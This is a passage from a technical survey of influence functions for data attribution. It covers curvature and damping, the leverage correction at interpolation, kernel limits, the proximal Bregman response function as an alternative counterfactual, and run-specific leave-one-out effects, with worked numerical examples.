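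The true Hessian of a trained network often has negative eigenvalues. In an image classifier that Schioppa and colleagues trained, the lowest was about −5, while the regularisation was of the order of $10^{-4}$. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make that Hessian positive definite, and the inverse would then scale a direction with curvature 0.01 by less than 0.2 instead of 100. When Schioppa and colleagues used the conjugate gradient method, which is designed for positive definite matrices, the influence scores had no predictive power, so they switched to a related method without that requirement.

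### A predicted minimum that retraining may miss

Negative curvature elsewhere in the landscape does not by itself invalidate the formula. Schioppa and colleagues proved that convexity is unnecessary as long as the Hessian at the trained parameters is non-singular. Write $L_t(\theta) = L(\theta) - t\,\ell(z, \theta)$ for the loss after $z$ has lost the weight $t$. If $\nabla L$ is continuously differentiable, then for all sufficiently small $t$ there is exactly one point $\theta(t)$ near $\theta^*$ with

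$$\nabla L_t(\theta(t)) = \nabla L(\theta^*),$$

and these points form a smooth path with initial velocity $H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$. The proof applies the implicit function theorem, which needs an invertible Hessian at one point and nothing more.

If $\theta^*$ is a stationary point, meaning its gradient is zero, then every point on the path is a stationary point of the reweighted loss. If $\theta^*$ is a strict local minimum, so are the nearby points on the path. The theorem also covers a model whose training stopped early. The leftover gradient then stays constant along the path, but it is not obvious why a retrained model should stop with the same leftover gradient.

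The result is local. It holds for sufficiently small $t$, and complete deletion may lie beyond that range. It also does not determine where an optimiser will end up, and Schioppa and colleagues stress that retraining from scratch on the reweighted loss may not lead to $\theta(t)$.

A model with one parameter shows how this can happen. Let the total loss be $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$, which has minima at −1 and 1, and let the example to be deleted contribute the term $-\theta/2$. Gradient descent with small steps from $\theta = 0.1$ ends at 1. The Hessian there is 8 and the example's gradient is $-\tfrac12$, so the formula predicts a move to 0.9375. The reduced loss has a local minimum close to this prediction, at 0.930, but retraining from the same starting point does not reach it. Without the example, the slope at 0.1 has the opposite sign, so gradient descent ends at −1.06.

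This case has no flat directions, so the Hessian is already invertible without pseudoinverses, damping or freezing. A better estimate of the curvature would only locate the wrong minimum more precisely.

### Why the formula gives zero at interpolation

When a model interpolates, each example's loss is zero. If losses cannot be negative, that is the minimum, so each example's gradient is also zero. The right-hand side of the linear equations is then zero, and the pseudoinverse, damping and freezing all return a response of zero. This is correct for warm-start retraining, because the trained parameters already minimise the reduced loss, but it can be badly wrong for cold-start retraining.

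A small penalty on the weights makes the size of the error easy to calculate. Take example $a$ with input $(1, 0)$ and target 1, example $b$ with input $(1, 1)$ and target 2, and the query $(0, 1)$, whose prediction is $w_2$. The objective is

$$J(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, it is strongly convex both before and after any deletion. Every model is unique, and so is every leave-one-out effect.

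Training on both examples gives the weights $(0.9999, 0.9902)$. Without $b$, only the penalty acts on $w_2$, so $w_2$ is exactly 0 and deleting $b$ changes the prediction by −0.990.

For the influence formula we need the Hessian and the gradient of $b$:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla \ell_b = -0.0099 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient is small because the model fits $b$ with an error of only −0.0099. The second entry of $H^{-1}(1, 1)^\top$ is 0.980, so the formula gives $0.980 \times (-0.0099) = -0.0097$, about a hundredth of the true change.

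The error arises because $H$ still includes the curvature contributed by $b$. Without $b$, the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1.01 and 0.01. The second weight now has a curvature of only 0.01, and dividing the same small gradient by it gives $-0.0099 / 0.01 = -0.990$, which is exactly right.

For a linear model with squared loss, this correction needs no new matrix inversion. Define the leverage of an example as $h_i = x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the fit at $x_i$ depends on that example's own target. By a standard identity for rank-one changes to a matrix, the Sherman–Morrison formula,

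$$(H - x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} x_i = \frac{H^{-1} x_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

Dividing the influence estimate by $1 - h_i$ thus gives the exact leave-one-out effect. The leverage of $b$ is 0.9902, and $-0.0097 / 0.0098 = -0.990$. The gap widens as the penalty weakens:

| $\lambda$ | True change | Influence formula | Share recovered, $1 - h_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.160 | −0.135 | 84% |
| 1 | −0.600 | −0.240 | 40% |
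| 0.1 | −0.916 | −0.077 | 8.4% |
| 0.01 | −0.990 | −0.0097 | 1.0% |

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the true change tends to −1 and the formula tends to 0. Gradient descent from zero weights without a penalty also produces a change of −1.

The leverages of all the examples add up to at most the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average leverage is at most 0.001, so the correction is negligible, which is why classical statisticians could often ignore it. When there are at least as many parameters as examples, every leverage can approach 1 if the penalty is weak.

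Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, turn the correction into a general method. For each example in a group, they take one Newton step on the loss without that example, using the Hessian of the remaining data, then add up the steps to estimate the effect of removing the group. They tested this on regularised logistic regression with fixed features from images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The ordinary formula usually underestimated the change, while the rescaled formula was close to the result of retraining. On a dataset of 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features, the two formulas agreed only under strong regularisation.

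Their analysis also explains why influence functions can rank examples well while getting the magnitudes wrong. If all examples have similar leverage, the formula shrinks their effects by similar factors and preserves the order. If leverages vary, the order can change. An example with a true effect of 1 and a leverage of 0.99 gets a score of 0.01, while one with a true effect of 0.1 and a leverage of 0.5 gets 0.05. In the cat-versus-dog experiment, the ordinary formula put some of the removed groups in the wrong order.

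Rescaling is harder to rely on in a deep network. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it only on logistic regression, where each deletion has one correct answer. Rescaling also divides one very small number by another. In the example above, if training stopped slightly early and left the error on $b$ off by 0.001, the rescaled estimate would move by 0.1. With no penalty and exact interpolation, the quotient is 0/0.

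It also does not remove the dependence on a selection rule. Suppose the penalty is on the distance from $(0, 3)$ instead of from zero. With the same $\lambda$, the trained weights are $(0.97, 1.05)$, and deleting $b$ now raises the prediction by 1.95. The rescaled formula gets this right too, because the error on $b$ has changed from −0.0099 to +0.0195. The formula uses this small error to determine how the parameters move when the data no longer constrain them.

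### Wide two-layer networks

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, found the same failure in neural networks. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units, training only the weights into that layer and penalising their distance from their initial values. As $m$ grows, such a network becomes closer to linear in its parameters, and its predictions approach those of kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

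Kernel regression has an exact leave-one-out formula. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between training inputs, $k_q$ the vector of similarities between the query and those inputs, $y$ the targets, and $B = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}$. The prediction without example $i$ is

$$F^{\setminus i}(q) = k_q^\top \left( B - \frac{B_i B_i^\top}{B_{ii}} \right) y,$$

where $B_i$ is the $i$-th column of $B$. One matrix inversion is enough for all the deletions, and the result contains no first-order approximation.

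Zhang and Zhang compared predicted changes in loss with those measured by retraining on two tasks, separating handwritten sevens from nines and cars from planes, each with 5,000 training images. As the network's width grew from 10,000 to 80,000 units, the correlation for the 40 most influential examples rose from 0.977 to 0.996 on the digits and from 0.968 to 0.996 on the photographs. The rank correlation on the photographs rose from 0.858 to 0.961.

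These correlations are very high for an overparameterised network, and they show that leave-one-out effects can be predictable when the training procedure selects a solution by a known rule. But this setting removes most of the usual ambiguity, because the initial weights were small, so every network started with outputs near zero, and wide networks trained from different seeds approach the same kernel predictor. The supporting theorem requires a width that grows with the eighth power of the number of examples. For 5,000 images, that factor alone is about $4 \times 10^{29}$, so the evidence for networks of practical width comes from the experiments.

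Zhang and Zhang then analysed the ordinary influence formula in the same limit. Let $\alpha_i$ be the $i$-th entry of $k_q^\top B$, the weight that the kernel predictor gives to target $i$ in its prediction for the query. The true change in that prediction is

$$F^{\setminus i}(q) - F(q) = \alpha_i \big( F^{\setminus i}(x_i) - y_i \big),$$

whereas the influence formula gives $\alpha_i \big( F(x_i) - y_i \big)$. The only difference is that the formula uses the error on example $i$ of the model that trained on it, instead of the error of a model that never saw it. In the two-weight example, these errors on $b$ are −0.0099 and −1.0099. A nearly interpolating model has almost no error on its training examples, however badly it would predict them if they were left out.

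The ratio of the two errors is again one minus the leverage. Zhang and Zhang prove that, apart from a second-order term that arises because they measure the squared error on the query, the formula misses at least a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\min} + \lambda}$$

of the true effect, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. If that eigenvalue is positive, the fraction tends to 1 as the regularisation weakens. For the two-weight model $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.382, so at $\lambda = 0.01$ the bound says that the formula misses at least 97% of the change in prediction. It actually misses 99%. In experiments with $\lambda$ between $1/16$ and 16, the bound tracked the measured errors well.

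They also found larger relative errors for training examples in sparsely populated regions of the data. A model can predict a typical image from its neighbours, but an unusual image has high leverage, meaning that the model's fit to it depends mainly on that image. The formula therefore tends to underestimate influence most severely for unusual examples, which are often what someone hopes to find when searching a dataset for the source of a strange prediction.

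### Curvature and damping in recent experiments

Large networks usually don't fit their training data exactly, so their gradients are not exactly zero, and the choice of damping visibly affects the influence scores. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), for example, had to compute a training example's influence under several damping constants because the Hessian of its small network was not invertible.

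Users often stop Koh and Liang's solver early to save time, which adds damping they didn't intend. The solver approximates the inverse by a sum of many terms, the Neumann series. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after $J$ terms with step size $\alpha$ is approximately the same as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. For example, a thousand steps of size 0.01 add 0.1. This is a thousand times the damping of $10^{-4}$ used in one of the paper's experiments, so the damping constant that the user sets may have almost no effect.

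Wang and colleagues' solver, ASTRA, converges faster in directions of low curvature. When they restricted the scores to directions of high curvature, agreement with retraining fell considerably, so the low-curvature directions matter. They measured agreement by training models on random halves of the data and calculating the rank correlation between the models' outputs and the summed scores of the examples in each half. For a convolutional image classifier, scores averaged over several trained networks gave a correlation of about 0.6 when computed with ASTRA and 0.25 when computed with a standard approximation to the curvature. The comparison used outputs averaged over seeds, so it does not show that either method predicts what a particular run would do without a particular example.

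In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested the quality of the curvature estimate more directly, on networks small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. They trained on 1,617 images of digits and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. More accurate curvature generally gave better scores. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused about 72% of the total drop in score from the best approximation to the one needing the least compute. After 1,000 passes it caused only 5%, as expected, because the two matrices become equal as the errors vanish.

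Hong and colleagues used a pseudoinverse that discards every eigenvalue smaller than $10^{-4}$ in magnitude, so that the choice of damping would not favour one method. They tested no other cutoffs, so the experiment cannot show how much the results depend on this one. The ranking of methods also may not hold for other models. Correcting the eigenvalues of K-FAC, the approximation that needs the least compute, usually helped in these small networks, but Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from the same correction and left it out of their evaluation.

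Methods that avoid the Hessian still involve this choice. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates influence by sampling parameters around the trained ones and measuring how the losses on the training example and the query vary together. A term that pulls the samples towards the trained parameters keeps them nearby. To leading order, the result equals the damped influence function, with the strength of the pull as the damping constant.

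Low damping also makes influence scores less stable, because the factor $1/(\text{curvature} + \delta)$ magnifies small changes in the data as well as real effects. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* found that the largest and smallest variances of an image classifier's features differed by a factor of more than 100,000. Using the ordinary Euclidean distance between features, it could not guarantee that the order of any pair of influence scores would survive a small change in the training data. It could guarantee the order of 68.7% of pairs using a distance that measures each change relative to the features' usual variation in that direction, which makes changes in low-variance directions count as larger. The second figure relies on a narrower definition of a small change, and does not mean that the data determine the low-variance directions any better. Raising the damping to stabilise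 the scores may discard part of the effect one wants to measure, since Wang and colleagues found that such directions contribute much of the agreement with retraining.

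## Local re-optimisation as the counterfactual

Influence functions often fail to predict the result of retraining a deep network without an example. One response is to keep the formula but change the counterfactual it is meant to estimate. The new counterfactual is how the trained model would adjust if one example's contribution to the loss were removed and the model otherwise stayed close to its current predictions and parameters, rather than what a new training run would have produced. This adjustment can be well defined even when the solution set is large, but it may differ greatly from the leave-one-out effect.

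### The fragility experiments

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence functions with retraining on datasets of increasing size. The smallest was Iris, which contains measurements of 150 flowers, and for which they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained a small network for 60,000 steps, deleted one example at a time, and continued training for 7,500 steps. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared predicted and measured changes over the top sixth of the training examples. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Increasing the width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it.

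Rank correlations were mostly lower in larger image classifiers. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss and its 40 most influential training examples, the correlation was 0.87 in a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in the 50-layer ResNet-50. Weight decay did not reliably raise the correlation. On CIFAR-10, the VGG13 network had a correlation of 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without it.

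On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But the measured effects were unreliable. Two more passes through the full dataset, with nothing deleted, changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.68, which could easily hide any effect of deleting a single image.

All these reference values came from warm-start retraining. Basu and colleagues checked this shortcut against training from scratch and found similar correlations. New runs ending at distant minimisers therefore do not fully explain the poor agreement.

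*Revisiting the fragility of influence functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. The trend that Basu and colleagues reported may have come from too few runs. However, the new experiment differed from the original by retraining only the last layer and deleting the 40 examples with the highest training loss. The paper did reproduce the poor results for larger networks. In ten repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST.

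Epifano and colleagues suspected that the tests were at fault rather than the formula. They showed two networks that each had a rank correlation of about 0.85 between estimated and measured changes, although the estimates matched the measurements apart from scale in one network and deviated widely in the other. They also found that the test loss of an MNIST network jumped sharply during continued training, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They concluded that it remains unclear whether the formula is fragile. But faulty reference values don't show that the formula is accurate, so researchers still needed a reference that it could reasonably be expected to match.

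### Five steps from retraining to the formula

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, proposed such a reference. They went from retraining to the influence formula in five steps, each changing one thing. Let $\theta^0$ be the initial parameters and $\theta^s$ the trained ones, which need not minimise the loss. As before, $L_t(\theta) = L(\theta) - t\,\ell(z,\theta)$ is the training loss with the weight of example $z$ reduced by $t$, and $t = 1/n$ deletes the example completely. The penalty $P(\theta) = \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$ corresponds to damping, and $B(\theta)$, defined below, measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of $\theta^s$.

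| Step | Objective before | Objective after | What the step does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | $L_t$, starting from $\theta^0$ | $L_t$, starting from $\theta^s$ | Changes the question |
| Proximity gap | $L_t$ | $L_t + P$ | Changes the question |
| Non-convergence gap | $L_t + P$ | $B - t\,\ell(z,\cdot) + P$ | Changes the question |
| Linearisation error | $B - t\,\ell(z,\cdot) + P$ | The same, with local approximations to the network and losses | Approximates the answer |
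| Solver error | Linearised objective, solved exactly | Linearised objective, solved approximately | Approximates the answer |

The warm-start gap arises because the formula takes derivatives at the trained parameters, so it is more closely related to continued training from those parameters than to a fresh run. This gap is zero when the loss is strongly convex. The proximity gap comes from damping. Stopping continued training after a limited number of steps has a similar effect to damping, at least for quadratic losses.

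The non-convergence gap arises when training stops early. Continued training without an example then mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of training for longer. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the loss on each is $\frac12(\theta - z_i)^2$, and training has stopped at $\theta^s = 2$, before reaching the mean, 3. If we delete the 6 and continue training, the parameter stays at 2, the mean of the other three. The deletion seems to have no effect, but continued training with the 6 would have moved the parameter to 3.

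The last two steps approximate the counterfactual without changing its definition. The first, linearisation, treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, approximates the losses by quadratics, and replaces the deleted example's loss by its tangent. This gives a system of linear equations whose exact solution is the influence estimate with the Gauss–Newton matrix and damping $\delta$. The second step is to solve this system, which users do only approximately for large networks.

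Koh and Liang reported that their series-based solver was more accurate than the conjugate gradient method. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different damping strengths for the two solvers. Changing the damping strength changes the problem being solved, so the resulting difference is easy to mistake for a solver error.

### The proximal Bregman response function

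After the third step, the objective defines what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

$$\theta^{b}(t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(F(x_i;\theta),\, F(x_i;\theta^s)\big)}_{\text{keep the predictions}} \;-\; \underbrace{t\,\ell(z,\theta)}_{\text{remove the example}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2}_{\text{stay close}}.$$

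The first term is $B(\theta)$. It uses the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above its tangent. If $c_i(u)$ is the loss on training example $i$ when the network outputs $u$, and $u^s$ is the output of the trained network, then

$$D_i(u, u^s) = c_i(u) - c_i(u^s) - \nabla c_i(u^s)^{\top}(u - u^s).$$

This term is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For squared loss it is the squared distance between the new and old predictions, and for cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. The true labels cancel in both cases, so minimising the term amounts to training the network on its own earlier predictions. The trained parameters already minimise it, even if training stopped early, so further training alone does not reduce it.

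The second term has a minus sign, so it decreases as the loss on $z$ increases. The sum in the first term still includes $z$, and its $z$ term holds the prediction for $z$ in place while the second term pushes it away from the label. Under squared loss with complete deletion, the quadratic parts of the two $z$ terms cancel, leaving a push proportional to the trained model's error on $z$.

The third term limits movement in the parameters. Without it, the model could change freely along any direction that leaves the training predictions alone.

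In the example with data 1, 2, 3 and 6, training stopped at 2. With $\delta = 0.25$, the objective is $\frac12(\theta-2)^2 - \frac18(\theta-6)^2 + \frac18(\theta-2)^2$, which is minimised at $\theta = 1$. The PBRF therefore gives a change of −1, whereas continued training gave no change. The influence formula gives −0.8, so its linearisation error is 0.2.

The penalty does not guarantee a unique minimiser for a deep network, because the objective may not be convex. Bae and colleagues assume uniqueness in their derivation, but in their experiments they start from $\theta^s$ and optimise for half as many epochs (passes through the data) as the original training. In practice, the PBRF is therefore a local solution that depends on the optimisation procedure, though much less than cold-start retraining does.

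Other researchers soon adopted this target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models because a deletion has no unique response when the Hessian is singular. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adapts it to changes in a graph's edges. *Steering by Influence* describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for this objective instead of an approximation to the original one. That is correct for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, but the formula still has linearisation error when the example is deleted completely.

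### How closely the formula matches the new target

Bae and colleagues tested the decomposition on logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons, an eight-layer autoencoder, four convolutional architectures and a small transformer. In each setting they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. Cold-start retraining used the same initial parameters as the original run and the same batch order for as many epochs as that run lasted. The warm-start gap therefore does not come from a change of seed, although training noise that amplifies small differences may instead explain part of the mismatch.

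Bae and colleagues report that the correlation between the formula's predictions and the results of retraining was 0.999 for logistic regression and 0.032 for an MLP. For the MLP, the predictions' correlation with the PBRF was 0.974. They then compared five architectures trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates, followed by the rank correlation.

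| Network | PBRF | Warm-start retraining | Cold-start retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Most of the correlations with retraining lie in that range, so their signs and order mean little. The correlations with the PBRF are clearly higher, but not all are close to 1. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation is 0.93 but the rank correlation is only 0.52, which suggests that a few large effects account for much of the agreement.

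Bae and colleagues also measured the size of each step by the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data. The scales differ between tasks, so the numbers in the next table can be compared only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
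| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The gaps that come from changing the counterfactual are much larger than the errors in estimating it. The two-layer transformer was trained for only ten epochs because it began to overfit after a few. Its largest gap came from non-convergence, though the warm-start gap was only slightly smaller. The non-convergence gap matters for language models because their training usually stops well before reaching a minimum. The transformer's linearisation and solver errors were also not negligible, so the near-zero values for small image classifiers may not carry over to larger language models.

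Later steps can partly undo earlier ones, so the sum of these five distances is only an upper bound on the distance between retraining and the formula, and the individual distances are not shares of that total. An average over the training set can also hide a large error on a few outputs.

Bae and colleagues also tested the effect of non-convergence more directly. They continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and subtracted one parameter change from the other. This removes the effect of longer training without using the PBRF objective. For MLPs on four datasets, the correlation with the influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm-start retraining and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. Much of the mismatch with warm-start retraining therefore came from comparing the model retrained without the example with one that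 had trained for less time.

The sizes of the steps also changed with the training conditions. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and weight decay reduced the discrepancy at every step. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth.

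### What the new target does and does not settle

The PBRF is a useful reference because it concerns the model that someone wants to explain, even if training stopped early, and anyone with that model and its training data can compute it by optimisation. Comparing the formula with the PBRF also isolates approximation error, which a better solver or curvature estimate may reduce. Better numerical methods will not remove a difference between the PBRF and retraining.

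But the PBRF no longer gives the result of training without the example. A model trained on an example and then adjusted to raise its loss on that example may differ from a model that never saw it. The example may have shaped features early in training that the other examples now maintain, and the first term of the objective is designed to preserve the predictions that depend on those features. Sindlinger and colleagues also list this change of target as a theoretical limitation of influence functions.

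Damping is the other main difficulty. In the earlier two-weight model, example $a$ has input $(1,0)$ and target 1, example $b$ has input $(1,1)$ and target 2, and the query is $(0,1)$. If training stops at $(1, 0.99)$, just short of the exact fit, the error on $b$ is −0.01. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, deleting $b$ changes the prediction on the query as follows.

| Damping $\delta$ | PBRF | Influence formula |
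|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.00 | −0.0098 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.0084 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.0040 |

The PBRF is the error on $b$ divided by $\delta$, because once $b$ is removed only the penalty restrains the second weight. Raising the damping $\delta$ a hundredfold therefore shrinks the target a hundredfold, and nothing in the data favours one value of $\delta$ over another. At $\delta = 0.01$ the target is close to −0.99, the result of retraining from zero weights, but only by coincidence. If training had stopped at 1.01 instead of 0.99, the error on $b$ and every entry in the table would have had the opposite sign.

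The example also shows that the formula need not approximate the PBRF well. At low damping it misses 99% of the effect because it does not remove the curvature that $b$ contributes, an omission that Rubinstein and Hopkins correct. Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. At very high damping, the PBRF and the formula both reduce to a small step along the example's gradient, so they must agree. High agreement is therefore informative only if there is a reason to choose that damping strength.

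If the model fits $b$ exactly, the PBRF gives no effect at any damping. More generally, for any network that interpolates under squared loss, the PBRF gives a definite answer for every training example, but that answer is always zero. When an example is deleted completely, its divergence term equals its loss and cancels it, and the trained parameters already minimise the remaining terms.

The effect of damping varies in practice. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied damping from 0.005 to 0.1 in a two-layer network and compared estimated group effects with retraining. Two of the four estimators had nearly constant rank correlations, and the other two were somewhat less stable. This is reassuring, but only for one small network and a twentyfold range, and the sizes of the estimated effects may change even when the rank correlation does not. *Taming Hyperparameter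 Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) points out that tuning such settings is itself a computational problem. Tuning damping to agree with retraining also makes retraining the standard again.

Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence functions do not need exact leave-one-out effects. In one test they gave random labels to a tenth of the training examples in a subset of MNIST, then ranked each example by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% by PBRF score contained over 80% of the mislabelled examples. This supports using the scores to clean data, but it is weak evidence about counterfactuals. Mislabelled examples tend to have high losses and unusual gradients, so a method can find them without predicting what retraining would do.

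### Later tests and a rival local question

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) object in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that Bae and colleagues chose the PBRF's objective to be closer to influence functions, which makes the high agreement between the two less surprising. Wei and colleagues consider the common case where someone has only the finished model, for instance after downloading it, and cannot rerun its training. They argue that one should then measure the model's sensitivity to a training example, since the example's contribution during training cannot be measured.

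Their reference is further training. From the finished parameters $\theta^s$, one trains further with and without the example, and averages the difference over the random choices $\xi$:

$$a(z,q) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[f\big(q,\, \theta^s + \Delta(D\setminus z, \xi)\big) - f\big(q,\, \theta^s + \Delta(D, \xi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters during further training. The subtraction removes the effect of longer training, as do the paired runs of Bae and colleagues. Unlike the PBRF, this reference keeps the ordinary training loss and does not penalise changes in predictions.

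On tabular, image and text data, Wei and colleagues found that simple gradient similarity could approximate further training well at first but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched the best results of gradient similarity. Influence functions therefore approximate ordinary further training less accurately than their agreement with the PBRF might suggest. Further training also requires choosing the number of additional steps, which plays a role similar to damping.

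The inverse Hessian and short training also disagreed in Li and colleagues' regularised logistic regression, where ranking examples by the effect of five gradient steps gave much the same order as ranking them by the effect of one. Starting from the trained parameters therefore does not define a single local counterfactual, even when the minimiser is unique. Longer training brings another problem in deep networks, where Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions have limited predictive power because parameters diverge as training proceeds, even when training is deterministic.

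In the most detailed recent test against the PBRF, *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) removed random groups of examples from three training sets and then optimised the PBRF objective numerically. They removed 30% of the data for a logistic regression on images of dogs and fish, 10% for an MLP on MNIST and 1% for a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In each case they used 100 groups and 100 queries, and compared the predicted changes in loss with those under the PBRF.

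The ordinary formula ranked the groups accurately but estimated the size of their effects less precisely. Choi and colleagues first rescaled each group's estimate using the curvature of the removed examples, which the ordinary formula ignores. This raised the median $R^2$ (1 for perfect predictions) in all three settings, reaching 0.891 for the logistic regression and 0.965 for the convolutional network. Dividing each group into two clusters and weighting them separately raised these figures to 0.945 and 0.975. The results show that the formula can rank effects under the PBRF well beyond single deletions. They do not show that the formula or the PBRF predicts retraining, because the reference used the same damping as the estimates and involved no model trained from scratch.

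Experiments that train new models have given more mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-type language models from the same initialisation, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They selected queries that only the full model handled correctly and checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. On average the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. Local scores can therefore help to find data worth investigating, but learning what the model would have done without those data still requires training it without them.

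## Fixing the training run and changing one example

Researchers can also define leave-one-out influence by repeating the original training run with the same initial parameters, batches and dropout masks, leaving out only the example. The effect then has a single value even if the loss has infinitely many minimisers. Unlike the PBRF, this counterfactual describes a model that never trained on the example. Its main weakness is that the value applies only to that run.

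### The run-specific leave-one-out effect

Let $\xi$ stand for all the random choices in a run and $\theta_T(D; \xi)$ for the parameters after $T$ steps. The run-specific leave-one-out effect is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_\xi(z, q) = f\big(q, \theta_T(D \setminus z; \xi)\big) - f\big(q, \theta_T(D; \xi)\big).$$

For example, in the two-weight model with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, fixing the starting weights at $(0,0)$ gives the effect of deleting $b$ on the query $(0,1)$ a single value, −1.

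Reusing the seed is not enough to keep $\xi$ fixed. With the same seed, a program will usually shuffle $n-1$ examples into a different order than $n$ examples, so deleting one example from the data file can change almost every batch. To isolate the example's effect, one has to keep the recorded batches and decide what takes the example's place in them.

That decision can change the sign of the effect. Suppose a model has one parameter, the learning rate is 0.1, and a batch of three examples has gradients 2, 4 and 6. The average gradient is 4, so the parameter moves by −0.4. The table shows what happens without the third example.

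| What takes the example's place | Average gradient | Step | Change in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, still dividing by 3 | 2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Nothing, dividing by 2 | 3 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Another example, with gradient 9 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, leave the removed example's slot empty and do not rescale the other gradients. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, do the same by setting the example's weight to zero, and call the problem single-model data attribution. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, fill the slot with other text, so their experiment measures the effect of replacing a text rather than removing it.

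When a run passes over the data several times, one can delete a single use of an example or every use. Wang and colleagues define the effect for a single use, because the same example can matter more at one step than at another. An influence function gives identical copies of an example the same score, regardless of when they appeared in the run.

Fixing the run also fixes the data that come after the change. This is not a problem if the dataset would have been the same anyway, but a reinforcement learner or a language model trained on its own outputs would have generated different data if it had learned something different. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes the effect of the change when the recorded data are replayed from its effect when the changed model collects new data, and constructs a simple decision problem in which the two effects have opposite signs.

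### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation estimates the run-specific effect without a second run. It reduces the example's weight gradually, as in the derivation of influence functions, but follows the resulting change through each training step instead of calculating how a minimum moves.

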